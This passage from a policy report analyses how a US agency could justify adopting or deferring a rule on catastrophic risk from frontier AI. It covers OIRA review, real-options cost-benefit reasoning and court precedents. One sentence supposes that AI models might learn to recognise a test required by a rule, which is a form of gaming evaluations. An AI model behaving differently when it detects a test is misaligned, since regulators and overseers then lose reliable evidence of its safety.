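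An outside panel can gather facts and advise, but the agency generally has to make the final decision itself. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), an appeals court held that agencies may not hand their decisions to outside bodies without clear permission from Congress. The agency could promise to publish a decision within 30 days of a panel's finding and to explain any disagreement with it.

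These limits also make the trigger harder to weaken. An agency that wanted to loosen a threshold just before a model crossed it would normally have to propose the change, take comments and defend its reasons, while a company can change its own policy the same day. Congress could still allow faster updates, for example by letting an agency tighten a threshold after a short comment period but requiring a full rulemaking to loosen it.

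## Justifying the choice to reviewers and courts

Circular A-4 directs an agency that regulates despite serious uncertainty to explain why it did not wait. OIRA reads the explanation before the agency publishes the rule, and a court reads it afterwards if someone sues. OIRA's staff check whether the calculation is sound, while judges mostly ask whether the agency looked at the evidence, considered the obvious alternatives and gave reasons that fit the statute. The agency should write the explanation before it decides, because courts disregard reasons that lawyers supply later.

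### A model explanation

Suppose the agency in the example adopts the repealable rule. It thinks it has a 50 percent chance of learning the truth during the one-year delay, and a 50 percent chance of repealing the rule if it proves unnecessary. Using the same invented inputs, its explanation might read as follows.

| Part | What the agency would write |
|---|---|
| What is unknown | Whether current models could help cause a catastrophe. We put the chance at 10 percent, and credible estimates differ widely. |
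| What waiting would reveal, and when | A one-year study would have an even chance of settling the question by January 2028. |
| Harm during the delay | Waiting would raise the overall risk of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, an expected loss of $5 billion. |
| Costs nobody can recover | $2 billion in upfront spending and $1 billion in first-year running costs. Prompt repeal would save the other $10 billion. |
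| Alternatives rejected | No rule (net benefit of zero), a permanent rule ($12 billion) and deferral ($13.4 billion). The chosen rule scores $14.25 billion. |
| What would change the choice | Deferral would be better if the chance of danger were below 8.4 percent, if the study had more than a 63 percent chance of settling the question, or if a catastrophe would cost less than $8.3 trillion. |

The rule comes out ahead by only $850 million, which is small given how rough the inputs are. The agency should admit this and say what decided the choice, such as an unwillingness to accept the extra 1-in-2,000 risk. It should also evaluate the versions with a sunset clause and a trigger, since a court may ask why the agency ignored them.

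An agency that defers could fill in the same six parts, and it will need its reasons if someone formally petitions for a rule.

### OIRA review in practice

OIRA normally has 90 days to review a draft rule. The OMB director can add 30 days, and the agency head can ask for more. Outsiders can request meetings, and OIRA collects comments from other agencies and White House offices. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, expect AI to need this kind of coordination. They worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush and estimate that it has had between 40 and 60 staff since 1990.

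OIRA rarely rejects a rule outright. Susan Dudley reported in 2022 that it returned fewer than 1 percent of the rules agencies submitted, and that agencies withdrew about 6 percent. Most disagreements end in changes to the rule's text or its analysis. OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, describes what the analysis should include. The comparison between acting now and deferring belongs among the alternatives, where reviewers will look for it.

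The ten-for-one order is a separate constraint, based on costs alone and not benefits. In the example, the permanent rule has a net benefit of $12 billion, but it costs developers $13 billion, and the agency would have to offset all of that cost. Deferral costs nothing under the order. The exemptions for advance notices and national security are unlikely to cover the rule itself. The OMB director can exempt other categories of rule, which may be the most realistic route for a rule on catastrophic risk. An executive order also can't override a statute, so an agency with a deadline from Congress has to meet it even if it hasn't found ten rules to repeal.

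If an agency is waiting because it lacks offsets, it should say so. Describing the delay as research would mislead OIRA and the public, and could make the delay harder to defend in court.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Circular A-4 is guidance within the executive branch and does not bind courts, and Executive Order 12866 creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer therefore cannot overturn a rule just because the agency skipped a real-options calculation. But the analysis becomes part of the record that courts review, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means poorly reasoned. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency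 relied on that analysis.

The leading case on uncertainty concerns car safety. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Four years later its safety agency dropped the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and people could easily detach most of them. The agency said it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in seatbelt use, and the rule needed a 13-point rise to justify its cost.

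In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary. The justices agreed that serious uncertainty can justify withdrawing a safety standard or never issuing it. But the agency had to explain the available evidence and connect it to the decision, not just cite "substantial uncertainty." The agency had also never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court disregarded the carmakers' lawyers' arguments against that option because the agency had not made them itself.

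An AI agency could easily repeat this mistake. If models learned to recognise a test that a rule required, the agency might be tempted to drop the whole rule, but under *State Farm* it should first consider replacing the test. The case also affects the value of a repealable rule, because an agency must give fuller reasons for repealing a rule than for never adopting one. This slows the repeal of unnecessary rules but gives necessary ones some protection.

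The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) shows how an agency can successfully defend a decision based on limited evidence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had relaxed three limits on media ownership, and opponents said it knew too little about the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The FCC admitted the gaps in its data, but it had repeatedly asked for more and received nothing suggesting that the change was likely to cause harm. It had also considered two studies its opponents relied on and interpreted them differently. The justices unanimously upheld the decision, noting that agencies often lack perfect data and have no general duty to commission their own studies.

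An agency writing an AI rule should therefore publish what it doesn't know and ask for evidence. But it should be careful about what it infers from silence, because a developer with worrying test results has little reason to volunteer them.

### The option value of delay in court

The D.C. Circuit directly considered the option value of delay in *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015). The Interior Department had approved a plan for up to 15 offshore oil lease sales between 2012 and 2017. An environmental group argued that Interior should have put a dollar value on waiting, because over time drilling gets safer and people learn more about the damage it does. Interior had earlier denied a petition on this point but claimed to be studying it, according to The Conversation's *Offshore drilling*.

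The D.C. Circuit accepted the economic reasoning and described a "tangible present economic benefit" from delay. It still ruled for Interior, which had discussed the value of waiting without quantifying it and had put off sales in two Arctic areas until late in the plan to gather more information. There was no established method for calculating that value for offshore leases, and the group had not proposed one. The judges called their holding narrow and wrote that if the method had been well established, it might have been irrational for Interior not to use it.

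The group's lawyer, Livermore, had argued for the calculation in an academic article, *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*. He wrote that ignoring option value leads the government to lease too early and exposes it to lawsuits. The judges cited the article as evidence of how much data the calculation would need.

Ten years later, the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning in *Healthy Gulf v. United States Department of the Interior* (2025). Interior had modelled the risk of oil spills numerically but described the burdens on coastal communities only in words. The court accepted the difference because no settled method existed for pricing those burdens. An AI agency could probably also give compliance costs in dollars and describe a possible catastrophe in words, if it explained why. OIRA would be harder to satisfy, because a rule this expensive needs a formal probability analysis.

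*Jewell* is a precedent for how to analyse waiting, but it does not support waiting on an AI rule, because delaying a lease also delays the risky activity, which delaying an AI rule does not do.

The group also lost two other arguments because it had not raised them properly with Interior, which received 280,189 comments. For one argument, the group could point only to two passages in its 40-page comment. Anyone who wants a court to take deferral seriously should therefore name it as an alternative in their comment on the proposed rule and supply a method for valuing it.

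Courts also have to decide how much research is enough. Masinter (2020), in *The Value of Information*, suggests using the value of information to set a limit on reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Supreme Court has since taken a simpler approach, telling judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of these reviews. The ruling covers only environmental reviews, but it suggests that judges are unlikely to make an agency do more research.

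### Refusing to act, or taking too long

Agencies have more freedom when they do nothing, but that freedom has limits. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the authority, that the science was still uncertain, and that it preferred voluntary programmes and international negotiation.

The Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Clean Air Act made the decision depend on whether the emissions endangered public health or welfare, so the EPA's reasons had to address that question. The agency could decline to decide if the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgement, but it had to say so. Some remaining uncertainty was not enough, and a preference for other policies was irrelevant. The Court did not order the EPA to regulate. The agency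 found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endangered the public, then repealed that finding in February 2026.

If Congress told an agency to regulate AI models that pose an unreasonable risk, the agency might face the same problem. It could not refuse to regulate simply because companies had signed the White House Accord or because it hoped for a treaty with China, unless the statute let it consider those things. A lack of offsets under the ten-for-one order probably wouldn't justify refusing either.

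The main case on slow agencies is *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called *TRAC*. A consumer group asked the D.C. Circuit to make the FCC decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds, a question that had been pending for almost five years. The factors the judges listed include any timetable Congress has set, the agency's other priorities and the interests that delay harms. Courts should tolerate less delay when human health is at stake, and an agency can lose even if it acted in good faith. In *TRAC*, the judges ordered the FCC to report on its progress and left the decision on refunds to the agency.

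A one-year deferral with a study and a decision date would easily pass this test. An open-ended one might not, but a lawsuit would be a slow remedy. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), courts can compel only a specific step the law requires, and no statute now requires a rule on catastrophic AI risk. Someone could petition for one and sue if the agency never answered. In 2017 another appeals court ordered the EPA to propose new lead-paint standards within 90 days, but the EPA had granted the petition for them eight years earlier.

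### When the statute decides

A statute can forbid an agency from considering costs. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, though the agency still analyses those costs for OIRA and the public. A similar AI statute would rule out deferral in the example, because the only advantage of waiting there is that developers might avoid compliance costs.

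Other statutes require agencies to consider costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency with power to regulate where "appropriate and necessary" must give at least some attention to cost. Graham and Noe see this becoming the default and describe two recent rulings by federal trial courts in Texas. The first, in 2025, struck down an endangered species rule because the agency had not weighed benefits against costs. The second, in 2026, struck down a rule on what companies must report before they merge. The rule had tripled regulatory costs, and the agency had neither shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to them nor considered less burdensome alternatives. These rulings do not bind other courts, but the second concerned a reporting rule, so an agency should not assume that AI reporting duties are legally safe because they are cheaper than licensing.

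Congress can also forbid waiting by setting a deadline. In 1984 it went further, automatically banning the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land if the EPA missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. This threat gave companies a reason to want the standards finished. An AI statute could do the same, for example by barring the release of models above a set threshold until the agency issued its rule.

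A statute may even forbid acting early. In a 1980 case on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the Supreme Court threw out a stricter workplace limit because the government had not first found that the existing limit left a significant risk. If an AI statute required such a finding and the agency could not yet make it, deferral might be the only lawful choice.

### Authority for a frontier AI rule

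No federal statute expressly tells an agency to regulate catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so an agency would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for something else. This became harder after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, they also expect clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance.

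The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. That power would be hard to read as covering a duty to test models or delay their release. Congress also renews most of the Act only for limited periods. Export control law covers transfers to foreigners rather than domestic safety.

Emergency powers look no more promising. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise the President's tariffs. Graham and Noe report that three justices relied on the major questions doctrine and three on an ordinary reading of the law. Narrower rules do better, as when the Court in January 2022 blocked a COVID-19 vaccination-or-testing rule for large employers across industries but allowed a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities in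 Medicare and Medicaid.

Legal risk can change the comparison between acting now and deferring. Suppose a court would strike down the example rule 30 percent of the time, before developers had spent anything. With full learning and certain repeal, the repealable rule's score falls from 21 to 14.7 (in billions of dollars). If a later rule faced the same odds, deferral's score would fall from 18.8 to 13.2, so the agency would gain nothing by waiting. But if Congress passed a clear statute during the delay and the later rule's chance of surviving rose to 95 percent, deferral would score 17.9. Deferral scores higher only if the later rule's chance of surviving is above about 78 percent. An agency that waits for this reason should estimate how likely Congress is to act, and the slow progress of the AI bills so far suggests caution in that estimate.

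Congress can also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act by passing a resolution that the President signs. The agency then cannot reissue the rule in substantially the same form without a new law. Graham and Noe count 42 such resolutions between 1996 and early February 2026, including 22 from President Trump's second term. An agency that rushes out an AI rule could therefore lose the option to adopt a similar one later, and that loss should count among the hard-to-undo effects of acting. The danger is greatest for rules issued in the last months before a change of administration. At the average pace, a rule started in January 2027 would be finished in June 2029, a few months after the next president takes office.

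### A checklist for a finished analysis

A reader can spot most of the common faults without redoing the calculation.

| Fault | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|
| Inaction presented as deferral | The plan has no research budget or decision date |
| Research that could not change the decision | The agency names no result that would lead it to choose differently |
| Reassurance from a quiet period | The analysis cites the lack of a catastrophe as evidence of safety |
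| Harm counted twice | The same harm appears as a cost of deferral and a benefit of the rule |
| Option value counted twice | A separate line for option value is added to a score that already includes learning |
| Irreversibility on one side only | Sunk costs get a premium but lost lives do not, or the rule's sunk costs are missing |
| Static technology | The hazard and the rule's effectiveness are the same every year |
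| Instant rulemaking | Protection begins on the day the agency decides |
| Effortless repeal | An unnecessary rule ends at once, with no allowance for delay or opposition |
| False precision | The result depends on one probability, with no break-even value |
| Missing alternatives | The analysis compares only a permanent rule with no rule |
| Uncertainty as an excuse | The agency calls the evidence uncertain without describing it, or is really waiting for offsets |
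| Assumed authority | The agency relies on a statute's general purpose instead of a specific power |
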